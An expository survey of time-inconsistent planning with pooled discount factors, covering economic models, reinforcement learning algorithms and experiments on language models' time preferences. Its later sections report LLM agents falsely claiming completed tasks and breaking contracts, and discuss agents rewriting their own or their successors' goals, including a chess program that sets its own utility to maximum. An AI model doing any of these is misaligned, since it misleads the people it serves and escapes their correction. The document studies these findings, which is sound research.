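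The same reversal occurs when the pooled discount functions are ordinary exponentials. The table shows two problems for principals with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3 and equal weights. In one, the planner must do a job by date 10. In the other, it may collect a prize once, also by date 10. The job's cost and the prize both start at 1 and grow by 60% per period. All values are from the first self's perspective.

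| Planner | Cost of the job | Value of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | 0.96 | 19.2 |
| Sophisticated | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Naive | 19.2 | 13.3 |

The naive planner does the job on the last date and collects the prize one date early. The sophisticated planner acts immediately in both problems, which is nearly ideal for the job but terrible for the prize.

Kleinberg and colleagues found the same contrast on graphs with rewards instead of costs. A sophisticated planner may collect an exponentially small share of the best total, while a naive one always collects at least 1/b of it. This guarantee holds for pooled exponentials, with w₁ in place of 1/b, if the principals share the rewards. In the play-or-work problem, the principals have equal weights but don't share the rewards, and the naive planner gets only 31% of the committed value, less than the 50% the guarantee would require.

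Even with costs alone, foresight sometimes leads to a higher total cost. In another example from Kleinberg and colleagues, one route costs x now and appears to cost only 1 later, but at the next stage the planner will switch to a path that costs almost b. A second route costs nothing now and slightly less than bx + b later. Suppose b is 2 and x is 100. The naive planner overlooks the switch and takes the first route, for a total cost of about 102. The sophisticated planner foresees the switch, finds the second route slightly more attractive and takes it, for a total cost of about 202.

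Foresight can also make a larger reward less effective. In one of their tasks, a sophisticated planner starts if the reward for finishing is 9 or 11, but not if it is 10. At 10, a later self would take a route requiring more effort, which it would refuse at 9. The first self foresees the extra effort and doesn't start.

In the savings problem, whether foresight helps the first self depends on θ, the planner's reluctance to let consumption vary. The first self wants all its successors to save more. With θ = 2, foresight makes them save more, which is worth as much to the first self as 3% more consumption at every date. With θ = 0.5, foresight makes them save less, which leaves the first self 0.6% worse off.

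### A market against a planner

A planner that foresees its own behaviour can also do worse than a market in which everyone has the same preferences as the planner. *Equilibrium Welfare and Government Policy with Quasi-geometric Discounting* (Krusell, Kuruşçu and Smith, 2002) compares the two in a growth model with present-biased, sophisticated households. Neither the households nor the planner can commit, yet the market gives strictly higher welfare.

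The difference arises because the household and the planner expect saving to have different effects. A present-biased self wants its successor to save more, and can encourage this by leaving it richer. A household in a large market treats the return on capital as fixed, so it expects its successor to save a constant share of any extra wealth. The planner knows that the return falls as the economy accumulates capital, so it expects extra saving now to induce less saving later and therefore has a weaker reason to save.

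In the growth example with organizational equilibria, a principal who cares only about the present has 30% of the weight, and the Markov planner saves 27.0% of output. The formulas of Krusell and colleagues imply that the market would save 34.0%, almost as much as a committed planner. For the present self, moving from the Markov planner to the market would be worth the same as a 1.9% increase in consumption at every date. Later selves would also gain, because they would inherit more capital and they prefer the higher saving rate.

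A government that can't commit to future taxes doesn't improve on the market. Krusell and colleagues show that such a government reproduces the planner's outcome if it represents its current citizens and has enough tax instruments. Their proof covers logarithmic value and capital that lasts one period. In numerical examples with longer-lived capital and with θ between 0.5 and 7, the market still does better than the planner.

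The result depends on diminishing returns to capital. The savings problem has none, so a household that took the return as given would act exactly like the planner. The model also assumes that all households are alike, so each would have to contain both principals. If the principals traded separately, each would be time-consistent, as each is when the planner divides the stock between them. The mechanism seems likely to work for other pools whose selves want their successors to save more, but the proof covers only present bias.

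### Can trading partners drain a naive planner?

A planner that changes its mind might also lose value to others. In a Dutch book, or money pump, someone accepts a series of trades one by one and ends up with less than they started with. Laibson's *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (2018) gives an example with three days of consumption. The naive person has logarithmic utility and values each later day half as much as the present one. An equally weighted pool has the same preferences if one principal cares only about the present and the other doesn't discount.

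| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial holdings | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After the trade on day 1 | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| After the trade on day 2 | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 |

On day 1, the planner wants equal consumption on days 2 and 3, and trades away some of its total to get it. On day 2, it wants twice as much that day as on the next, and gives up more to undo the first trade. It ends up with less on every day, and the trader keeps about 0.33 of the original 6 units. A sophisticated planner would foresee the second trade and refuse the first.

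The trader can do this only as a monopolist. If traders compete, they have to offer better prices, and the planner moves from (3, 2, 1) to (3, 1.5, 1.5) and back without losing anything. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that no one falls for a Dutch book in a competitive equilibrium, whatever they believe about their own future behaviour. They assume preferences are time-separable, meaning the value of consumption on one date doesn't depend on consumption on another. A pooled objective with shared consumption meets this condition, so the theorem covers it as well as present-biased individuals.

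*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives a different condition. A planner can't impoverish itself in a market if someone with unchanging tastes could have chosen the same plan, as in the savings problem with logarithmic value.

Competition protects planners less if trading is costly. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) conclude that Dutch books are then plausible, but only for those who mispredict their own behaviour. For example, a naive planner might pay a fee for each reversal, even if every price is fair.

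A planner can also harm itself when prices are fair. In another of Laibson's examples, the planner starts with (2.5, 2, 1.5), trades in a competitive market, and ends up consuming (3, 2, 1). It loses nothing to the traders, but every self is worse off than if the planner had never traded, whether the planner is naive or sophisticated. Judged on day 1, the principal who cares only about the present still gains, because consumption that day rises from 2.5 to 3.

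## Which kind of planner does a learning or planning algorithm produce?

A program that serves a pooled objective may have no setting that makes it naive, sophisticated or committed. Its behaviour depends on how its algorithm compares actions, so two programs with the same principals, weights and discount factors can act differently.

Many such programs use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. At each step it observes a state, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Some methods estimate the discounted reward that will follow each action, called the action's value, and choose the action with the highest estimate. Others adjust the policy directly. Training usually consists of many separate runs, called episodes.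 Planning programs already have a model of the environment and use it to search through possible futures.

The standard methods use one reward and one discount factor. A designer with several principals could add up their rewards and discount the total at a single rate. The resulting agent would be time-consistent but would no longer serve the pooled objective. In the play-or-work problem, it would play forever whatever the discount factor, because play yields 0.5 per period and work only 0.3. Pitis notes that reinforcement learning researchers who merged objectives assumed equal time preferences without justifying it. An agent that keeps a separate discount factor for each principal can be a naive, sophisticated or committed planner.

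### Search that starts again at every date

A search program that replans from the current state at every date, with the usual weights, is a naive planner. In the play-or-work problem it therefore plays forever, which is worth 1.00.

In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) gave this classification for a single agent whose discounting changes with its age. They attribute such replanning to an agent that believes it is time-consistent but may not be. Their example is an agent that counts only the rewards of the current step and the next. It can collect a single reward, which grows from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. The agent always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects the reward. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, it would wait two steps and collect 3/4.

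Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead discount in this way. Lattimore and Hutter observe that serious inconsistency seems rare in such programs, presumably because few games reward endless delay. They also prove that an agent loses little if its discounting at successive dates is nearly consistent, so rounding errors do little harm. Cutting off a consistent discount function also has little effect if the cut-off is distant enough.

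With a pooled objective, looking further ahead can lead to a worse outcome. In the one-off task, a program that looks only at the present period and the next counts the full payoff from doing the job now, but only the cost of doing it next period. It therefore does the job at once, which is worth 0.5. If it looks one period further ahead, it calculates that waiting is worth 0.525, and it never does the job.

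A designer could make the search carry out the committed plan by having it keep discounting each principal's rewards from the original start date. To make it sophisticated, the designer could have it predict each later choice using the weights that will apply at that date. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate the second method with an agent that can take a reward of 4 at once or continue. At the first date it multiplies the rewards of three successive periods by 2, 1 and 2, so taking the 4 is worth 8. Continuing could bring rewards of 1, 1 and 3, worth 9, but at the next date the agent would choose the path that gives 1, 3 and 0, worth 5 by the first date's weights. A sophisticated agent therefore takes the 4, while a naive one continues and ends up with the rewards worth 5. They also prove that an ordinary search can't always reproduce sophisticated choices, whatever discount function the designer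 gives it.

### One value estimate for each principal

An agent can also learn a separate value estimate for each principal and add the estimates up when it chooses. Write Qᵢ(x, a) for principal i's value of taking action a in state x. Suppose that the agent chooses the action with the highest w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂, apart from occasional experiments. After moving from state x to state x′, it adjusts Qᵢ(x, a) towards

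uᵢ(x, a) + δᵢQᵢ(x′, a′)

where a′ is the action it actually takes in x′. This learning rule has the name Sarsa, after the sequence of state, action, reward, state and action that it uses.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that an agent built from such estimates achieves a globally optimal policy. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result, with a proof that depends on a common discount factor γ. With a common factor, the weighted sum of the targets is the pooled reward plus γ times the pooled value of the best next action, which is the usual equation for an optimal policy.

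With different discount factors, this step of the proof fails. The agent will choose its next action by comparing w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂, but from the present date the next state is worth w₁δ₁Q₁ + w₂δ₂Q₂. If the estimates converge, each action is therefore the best response to the actions that follow, judged by the weights that apply when the agent takes it. This is the definition of a Markov equilibrium. The classification follows from the update rule, but neither Russell and Zimdars nor Laroche and colleagues state it.

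The table shows the result of applying the rule to the play-or-work problem. In each sum, the first number is the impatient principal's value and the second is the patient principal's.

| Assumption about later periods | Play now | Work now |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always plays | 1.00 + 0 = 1.00 | 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80 |
| The agent always works | 0.50 + 2.70 = 3.20 | 0 + 3.00 = 3.00 |
| Each principal gets their own way | 1.00 + 2.70 = 3.70 | 0.50 + 3.00 = 3.50 |

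Play is ahead by 0.20 in every row because the action taken now doesn't affect what happens later. An agent that learns from its own behaviour therefore ends up in the first row, where its estimates are correct and it plays forever.

### When each estimate assumes control

The last row of the table comes from a different learning rule, Q-learning. It bases each principal's estimate on the next action that would be best for that principal, rather than the one the agent actually takes. The impatient principal's estimate is calculated as if the agent will always play from then on, and the patient principal's as if it will always work. The agent plays and expects 3.70 in total, although no plan is worth more than 3.20.

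These estimates assume two plans that the agent could never carry out together, so the error differs from the naive planner's. Russell and Zimdars reported that local Q-learning leads to globally suboptimal behaviour. Laroche and colleagues, who call such estimates "egocentric", show that they can paralyse an agent even when all the objectives have the same discount factor. Suppose the agent can reach either of two goals, each worth 1, and reaching one ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, pursuing a goal is worth 1. Each estimate assumes that the agent will pursue that estimate's goal next, so waiting for a step appears to be worth 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, and the agent waits forever.

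They observed this in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Pac-Man in which the player collects fruit in a maze while avoiding two ghosts. The agent had one estimate for each place where a fruit could be. When the discount factor was 0.9, the egocentric agent went to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With the same factor, estimates that followed the agent's actual choices produced nearly optimal play. An egocentric agent with a factor of 0.4 also did well, but it performed much worse once the researchers added random noise to the rewards.

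In the one-off task, the naive and egocentric errors can lead to different behaviour. If the job pays 2.75 instead of 2.5, doing it now is worth 0.65 and the best plan that delays it is worth 0.6375, so a naive planner does it at once. With egocentric estimates, a period's delay is worth ½ × 0.9 × 1.475 = 0.664, because the impatient principal's value is estimated as if the job will never be done. This is more than 0.65, so the agent waits, and it does the same in every later period.

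### Many discount factors in one network

In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to estimate each action's value under many discount factors at once. The agent chooses actions by a weighted sum of these values. With suitable weights, the sum discounts rewards approximately hyperbolically, as it does for a group whose members differ in patience.

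The kind of planner this produces depends on which next action is used to update each estimate. Fedus and colleagues define all the estimates in their equations as values of one shared policy, which would lead to a Markov equilibrium. But they learn the estimates by standard Q-learning, which normally updates each estimate using the next action with the highest value under that estimate. If the network did this separately for each discount factor, the estimates would be egocentric.

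Their first experiment can't distinguish the two, because the agent makes only one decision and so has no opportunity to abandon a plan. It chooses among numbered paths, whose rewards grow in proportion to the path's number and whose lengths grow with its square. It then follows the chosen path to the end, with a constant but unknown risk of dying at each step. The hyperbolic estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for estimates that used a single discount factor. An agent with several decisions to make should treat its survival as evidence that the risk is low, rather than restart the hyperbolic schedule each time.

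In a second experiment, on Atari games, the hyperbolic agent outperformed a strong existing agent in 14 of 19 games. An agent that learned the same set of estimates but acted on only one of them did nearly as well, so the improvement seems to come from what the network learns by making many predictions rather than from hyperbolic choice.

### Adjusting the policy directly

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, rather than choosing actions by comparing value estimates. They change these parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, in whatever direction raises the expected return from the start of the episode. This optimizes all later actions for the first date's objective, so the method searches for the committed plan.

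How close it gets depends on which plans the policy can represent. Playing instead of working at date t changes the pooled value at the first date by

0.5 × 0.5ᵗ − 0.3 × 0.9ᵗ

This is +0.20 at date 0, −0.02 at date 1, −0.118 at date 2 and negative at every later date. If the policy can depend on the date, the agent learns to play once and then work forever, for a value of 3.20. The figure at date 1 is close to zero, so an agent with noisy data might well play twice, but it would lose only 0.02.

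If the policy can't depend on the date or on past actions, the agent must play with the same probability p in every period. The effects at all dates then add up to −2, and the return is 3 − 2p. The agent therefore learns to work forever, which has a value of 3.00. Pitis published both values, but the conclusion that a policy gradient method would reach them follows from the method's update rule.

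### Leaving out the discount on later steps

In practice, many policy gradient programs omit part of the correct formula. For a pooled objective, the full update is the average over episodes of a sum with one term for each date t:

(w₁δ₁ᵗQ₁ + w₂δ₂ᵗQ₂) × ψₜ

Here Qᵢ is principal i's value of the action taken at date t, discounted back to that date, and ψₜ is the change in the policy's parameters that makes this action more likely. The factors wᵢδᵢᵗ are the shrinking weights that time consistency requires. A program that omits δᵢᵗ but still discounts within Qᵢ uses the original weights wᵢ at every date.

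In the play-or-work problem, play then has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.20 at every date. The agent learns to play forever, whether or not its policy can depend on the date. The omission has turned a method for finding the committed plan into one for finding the Markov equilibrium. This conclusion also follows from the update rule. The published work on the omission concerns agents with a single discount factor.

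Nota and Thomas (2019) prove in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that, for such agents, the shortened update need not be the gradient of any function, so the program may not be maximizing anything. They also give an example in which the update leads to the worst possible policy. The discount factor is 0, so only the first reward should count, and one adjustable number controls the choice in every state. The first state pushes that number toward the better action with a strength of 2. The second pushes it toward the other action with a strength of 4, and the shortened update gives this push full weight. The agent gets a first reward of −1 and a total of −99, while the opposite policy would have given it 1 and 99.

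Nota and Thomas reviewed eight widely used algorithms, including PPO, A3C and SAC, and found that the implementations leave out the outer discount factor. Only one of the eight papers that introduced the algorithms acknowledged the omission. Nota and Thomas caution that the theorem does not apply directly to each algorithm, because the algorithms also differ in how they sample experience and in other respects.

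*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the shortened update as a biased approximation of the gradient of undiscounted reward. That view also predicts that the agent will play forever in the play-or-work problem, since play yields more per period. But it can't explain the one-off task. Without discounting, the job is worth 1.5 whenever the agent does it, so no date is better than another, but the shortened update still has a definite resting point. The update makes acting more likely when acting is worth more than waiting by the original weights, and less likely when it is worth less. Acting and waiting are worth the same when the agent acts with probability 7/12, which is the randomised Markov equilibrium.

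### What a memory changes

Memory helps an agent only if the agent's algorithm gives it a reason to use that memory. Suppose an agent in the play-or-work problem records whether it has ever played. If it is trained by a policy gradient method with the full discount weights, it can learn to use this record to play once and then work.

An agent that learns values from its own behaviour can't keep to that plan, because it would again prefer to play first at the second date. The record makes it possible to deter a lapse by threatening to play forever, but the agent is unlikely to find that equilibrium. Suppose it repeatedly computes the values of its current policy and then switches to the best action in each state. Of the four possible starting policies (play or work before a lapse, and play or work after one), three lead to playing forever. The fourth, working before a lapse and playing after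 it, stays in place.

Pitis's running factors, which store the drifting weights as part of the state, avoid this problem by changing how the agent adds up the values. With them, a replanning search and a value-learning agent would both follow the committed plan.

The state sometimes shows how much time has passed. In the savings problem the stock falls steadily, so if every training episode starts with the same stock, each stock level corresponds to one date. A policy that depends only on the stock could then carry out the committed plan exactly, but after an unexpected loss it would act as if the date were later. If the policy can only consume a fixed share of the stock, the full policy gradient instead leads to the best constant share, 1.15% a year.

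The table extends the comparison to the other two problems. Savings figures are gains over the naive planner's path, expressed as a permanent rise in consumption.

| Algorithm | Play-or-work | One-off task | Savings | Kind of planner | Basis of the classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search from the current state | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | Naive | Published by Lattimore and Hutter for one agent |
| Summed estimates that follow the agent's own choices | 1.00 | 0.5 if they settle | 0 | Sophisticated, Markov | Update rule |
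| Summed estimates that each assume control | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | None of the three | Error published for a common discount factor, otherwise update rule |
| Full policy gradient, same rule at every date | 3.00 | 0.503 | 8.0% | Committed, within the limits of the policy | Update rule |
| Full policy gradient, policy can depend on the date | 3.20 | 0.525 | 9.4% | Committed | Update rule |
| Policy gradient without the outer discount, same rule at every date | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0 | Sophisticated, Markov | Update rule |

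The figure of 0.503 comes from a policy that does the job with 76% probability at every date. The best plan is to wait exactly one period, and an agent that can't count periods can best approximate this by randomising. In the savings problem, the first three methods all consume one sixtieth of the stock each year, because with logarithmic value their different assumptions about later consumption don't affect how much they consume now.

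### Algorithms built to find an equilibrium

A few researchers have designed algorithms specifically for sophisticated agents. Cao and Wang write that the earlier reinforcement learning methods they cite for hyperbolic and other non-exponential discounting mainly sought the best plan for the first self. Their own method repeatedly computes the current policy's value for each discount factor, averages these values, and replaces the policy with one that gives better actions a higher probability. The replacement step uses the entropy bonus that guarantees an equilibrium exists.

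In a test with six states and equally weighted discount factors of 0.85 and 0.10, the error shrank exponentially. Cao and Wang prove that this always happens if the agent discounts heavily enough and some further conditions hold. After enough rounds, no self can gain much by departing from the policy.

The method can fail when one principal is very patient. In the paper's counterexample, the discount factors are 0.99 and 0.01. Each period in a bad state gives a reward of −2, and leaving it gives a further −4. Leaving now is worth the extra −4 if the agent otherwise expects to stay for a long time, but not if it expects to leave at the next opportunity. The computed policy alternates between leaving with near certainty and leaving about 1% of the time, and the estimated value of the bad state swings between about −3 and −51.

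The one-off task has the same structure. Suppose the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(value/λ), where a higher λ makes its choices more random, and fully recomputes the values after each policy change. With λ = 0.05, it settles on doing the job with a probability of about 53% in each period. With λ = 0.01, its policy alternates between doing the job almost certainly and doing it with a probability of 8%. A policy gradient without the outer discount avoids this alternation if its steps are small enough.

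Problems with a last date are easier, because an algorithm can work backwards from it. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) develops a policy iteration method for them and combines it with standard ways of learning from simulated experience. Its example is a mean-variance problem, in which an investor wants a high expected return and a low variance. The investor is time-inconsistent even without discounting, because each self measures the variance from its own date. The paper leaves some details of training open, and leaves more complex problems and comparisons with other algorithms to future work.

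Guo, Huang and Yu (2026), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, extend this kind of learning to continuous time without requiring a model of the environment. Their algorithm turns the search for an equilibrium into a series of ordinary problems:

1. Hold fixed the current predictions of how later behaviour will turn out by earlier selves' preferences. Adding these to the reward gives a time-consistent problem, and a policy gradient method improves the policy for it.
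2. Hold the policy fixed and update the predictions until they match what the policy produces.
3. Repeat both steps until neither the policy nor the predictions change.

They tested the method on two financial problems whose equilibria they could calculate independently. In the mean-variance problem, the learned policy was close to the true equilibrium after 10,000 episodes, and the method converged faster and more accurately than one that uses randomised policies. The second problem was to manage a portfolio that tracks a target under non-exponential discounting. The learned policy was again close to the equilibrium, but varied noticeably more between training runs than a policy learned under exponential discounting.

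These tests show that the algorithm can find an equilibrium, but they don't show that the equilibrium has a high value. Guo and colleagues, like Cao and Wang, look for policies that depend only on the date and the current state. In the play-or-work problem, the only such equilibrium is to play forever, so a perfectly trained agent would get 1.00, the same as a naive search. But in the one-off task with a last date of 10, the same kind of training would raise the value from 0.218 to 0.5.

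Lattimore and Hutter allow policies that depend on the whole past, and prove that an equilibrium always exists in their setting, though there may be several. In their example of the growing reward, the agent can collect at odd steps or at even steps, so the first self gets either 1/2 or 2/3. They see having to choose between equilibria as a further reason to give agents time-consistent discounting.

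## What do language-model agents do, and would an AI system bind itself?

An algorithm can keep a separate discount factor for each principal, but a large language model usually has no explicit discount function. It can still serve several people who differ in patience.

### Where a pooled objective could come from

One source is the agent's instructions. A company might deploy an agent to raise this quarter's sales, while the customer using it wants help saving for retirement. An instruction to give both parties equal consideration sets the weights but not the date from which to discount. An agent that rereads this instruction at every step may well reapply equal weights each time, which makes its preferences time-invariant and therefore time-inconsistent. An agent that can still see its earlier plan might instead treat the balance between the parties as settled.

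Another source is training on many people's judgements. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to match the preferences of a simulated citizen assembly with members based on US census data. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Buchanan and Foster similarly trained a model to have a chosen attitude to risk. They point out that people can't specify their preferences in advance for every decision they delegate, so the model's defaults fill the gaps.

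What a model learns about time from mixed judgements depends on whether the judges choose between options or rate them. Suppose half the judges have a discount factor of 0.9 and half 0.3, and they choose between 10 now and 15 next period. They split evenly, and do so again if both offers move a period later, because no judge's own ranking changes. If they instead rate what each option is worth to them, the average ratings are 10 and 9 for the first pair, and 6 and 6.75 for the second. The pooled planner's preference reversal therefore appears in the average ratings but not in the votes.

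### Choices between sooner and later rewards

Most experiments on time preference ask a model to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reports that every model tested discounted more steeply than people do, for amounts up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years. Later results vary. In *Utility Engineering*, a hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely and an exponential curve fitted poorly. The hyperbolic fit improved with model size, although the main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve. A hyperbolic curve can describe one impulsive person as well as a group whose members discount at different rates, so this fit doesn't show that the model has absorbed a mixture of human discount rates.

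*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models, including several that reason before they answer, did not discount delayed rewards in an orderly way. Their choices did not vary with the delay and the size of the extra reward in the way any standard discount function predicts.

A model that serves two parties also has to represent each one's patience. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, then offered them choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. They calculated each model's discount factor from the point at which it switched to waiting. Changing the instruction could have moved this factor by up to 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner's and Grok-3-mini's factors moved by close to that amount, and GPT-4o's moved in the wrong direction.

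*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) examines both the choices and the internal workings of language models. It reports discount rates three to eight times lower than people's, with a reward losing half its value after about 77 days for people and more than 200 days for the models. Step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more present-biased but an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

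Thirty models also chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, sometimes with a deadline. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Only frontier models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose correctly in 95–100% of cases.

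Four methods traced the preference to the same group of layers in the middle and upper part of Qwen3-4B. Adding a fixed vector to one layer's activity multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, though stronger interventions degraded the text. A developer might therefore be able to set a model's patience directly. The experiment treated patience as a single quantity and did not look for separate representations of different people's patience.

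### Waiting, minute by minute

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow experiment, in which children can eat one treat now or wait for two. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose whether to eat or wait once per simulated minute, for about 20 minutes. Eating earned 1 point and ended the run, while waiting to the end earned 2. In 19,200 runs, 12.5% of the agents ate at the start, 11.6% ate later and 75.9% waited to the end.

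The odds of eating in any given minute were 22% lower for agents that couldn't see what others did and 42% higher for agents that had to question themselves before each choice. Personas mattered far more. Agents told to act as a child had 66 times the odds of eating of those told to act as an adult. Without personas for age and craving, nearly all agents waited.

Discounting can't explain why some agents waited at first and gave in later, even though they look like naive planners. The 2 points for waiting get closer every minute, while eating always earns 1. If waiting is worthwhile at the start, it is even more worthwhile later under any discount function that falls with delay, so a pooled planner would either eat at once or never eat. Something else, such as the persona, the other agents or chance, must have led the late eaters to give in.

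Questionnaires may also be a poor guide to behaviour over time. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compares 15 standard tests of preferences with choices in three multi-round games about shared resources and risks. The tests did not consistently predict the choices, although behaviour in one game helped predict behaviour in the others. The paper models the choices with a single discount factor and a probability that the agent looks only one step ahead. Anyone who fitted this model to a pooled planner would mistake its reversals for short-sightedness or noise.

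None of these experiments asked a model to plan for principals with different discount rates and then let it choose again when the plan came due. To tell whether the model was a naive, sophisticated or committed planner, an experimenter would also have to ask it beforehand what it expected to choose and offer it a way to commit.

### Do agents foresee their own behaviour?

An agent can't foresee its later choices unless it knows whether it will be running then. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 293 requests, such as one for a reminder the next morning. With no tools and no information about how they ran, four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters promised something impossible or falsely claimed to have done it in 45.9% of replies, compared with 4.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Even when a suitable tool was available, every model sometimes made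 a promise without calling the tool needed to keep it.

It is harder for a model to predict what it will choose later. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which several models, including GPT-4, predicted their own answers fairly well. But when two decision rules applied equally, the models were barely better than chance at predicting which one they would use.

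*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment closer to the pooled planner's situation. The experimenters fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each with different weights on five features of a product. The weights the models reported correlated with those that drove their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. But the models may have learned the weights as facts about themselves, without observing their own decisions. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), more capable models are no better at describing how they behave across different contexts.

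*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a more direct test of foresight. A model is given an ethical dilemma and must predict, without working through it, what it will conclude after reasoning step by step. The test measures whether the model can foresee the effect of more reasoning, which may be easier or harder than foreseeing a change in its weights.

Moderate self-knowledge may not be enough, because a planner can foresee up to two thirds of the change in its weights and still never do the one-off task.

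Agents also abandon plans for reasons unrelated to time preference. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then act step by step. On three of four benchmarks, the agents carried out the steps in order in only 12–45% of runs, and they did worse with longer plans. When a separate program enforced the chosen type of plan, success rose from 48% to 92% on simulated household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software repairs. The best method for household tasks tried several plans and kept the most promising result, so extra attempts probably account for part of the gain. Because agents often drop plans for other reasons, a broken plan is weak evidence that an agent's weights have reset.

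Language-model agents also have a poor record with agreements. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents violated contracts when it was convenient. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested an option contract meant to protect one party's investment. The contract failed when the agents could renegotiate it, but a suitably priced version that ruled out renegotiation worked in every game. These contracts were between separate agents, but the successive selves of one planner would face the same temptation to reopen a deal.

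### A simulated learner that accepts commitment

Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2010), in *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making*, did offer a commitment option to a much simpler learner, made up of 1,000 exponential discounters with discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each discounter learns its own values from the same experience, and the learner favours the option they value more on average. It can take 10 units of reward after one step or 50 units after 50 steps. A hundred steps before this choice, it can commit to the larger reward by removing the smaller one.

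The average of so many discount functions is close to 1/(1 + t). When the choice arrives, the smaller reward is therefore worth 10/2 = 5 and the larger one 50/51 = 0.98. A hundred steps earlier, they are worth 10/102 = 0.10 and 50/151 = 0.33. The learner took the smaller reward 5.2 times as often as the larger one, but when it could remove the smaller reward in advance, it did so 2.3 times as often as it kept it. By contrast, each individual discounter that prefers the smaller reward also prefers to keep it available.

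The learner is sophisticated because it values leaving the choice open according to what it actually does when it faces that choice, and this is why it commits. The table compares it with two other planners that have the same discounters, using 1/(1 + t) as the average discount function.

| Planner | What it expects at the later choice | Value of keeping both rewards | Value of removing the smaller one |
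|---|---|---|---|
| The simulated learner | Usually the smaller reward | 0.14 | 0.331 |
| Naive | The larger reward | 0.331 | 0.331 |
| Summed estimates that each assume control | Whichever reward each discounter prefers | 0.332 | 0.331 |

A naive planner would not pay even a small fee to commit, and a planner whose estimates each assume control would turn down an offer to commit for free.

For commitment to be the better option with these rewards, the learner also has to receive the offer at least 11 steps before the choice. The preference for commitment can also depend on a single very patient discounter. When Kurth-Nelson and Redish reduced the pool to 100 discounters, the highest discount factor fell from 0.999 to 0.99 and the preference disappeared. Raising that one factor back to 0.999 restored it.

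Three rival models of hyperbolic discounting never committed, because they store a single value for each state rather than a separate one for each discounter. A later review, *Don't Let Me Do That!* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2012), argues that a system with several discount rates best explains why people and animals commit themselves.

### Which agents would change their own goals?

The simulated learner could use only the commitment option its designers had built in. An agent that can rewrite its own program could also change its objective. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves that whether it would do so depends on how it evaluates the future.

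| Agent | Judges the future by | Foresees how a change would alter its behaviour? | Attitude to changing its goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Either way | Adopts goals that are easy to satisfy |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | No | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present goals | Yes | Makes only changes that do no harm by its present goals |

The paper's example is a chess program that discovers a command for setting its own utility to the maximum. A hedonistic agent uses the command, but a realistic agent doesn't, because its later self would no longer try to win. An ignorant agent might use it by accident.

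Everitt and colleagues assume a single exponential discount factor, so the agent's goals stay the same unless it changes them. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) likewise concludes that an agent which judges changes by its present utility will not change its utility function or its discounting. For a pooled planner, the same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion, because if the planner changes nothing, its next self will reset the weights and rank futures differently. A realistic planner can therefore preserve its own ranking only by changing its successor's objective.

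In the play-or-work problem, the first self would give the next self weights of 0.5 and 0.9 instead of 1 and 1, so that the next self chooses to work. If every self adjusts its successor's weights in this way, the weights change over time as time consistency requires, and the planner follows the committed plan without outside help.

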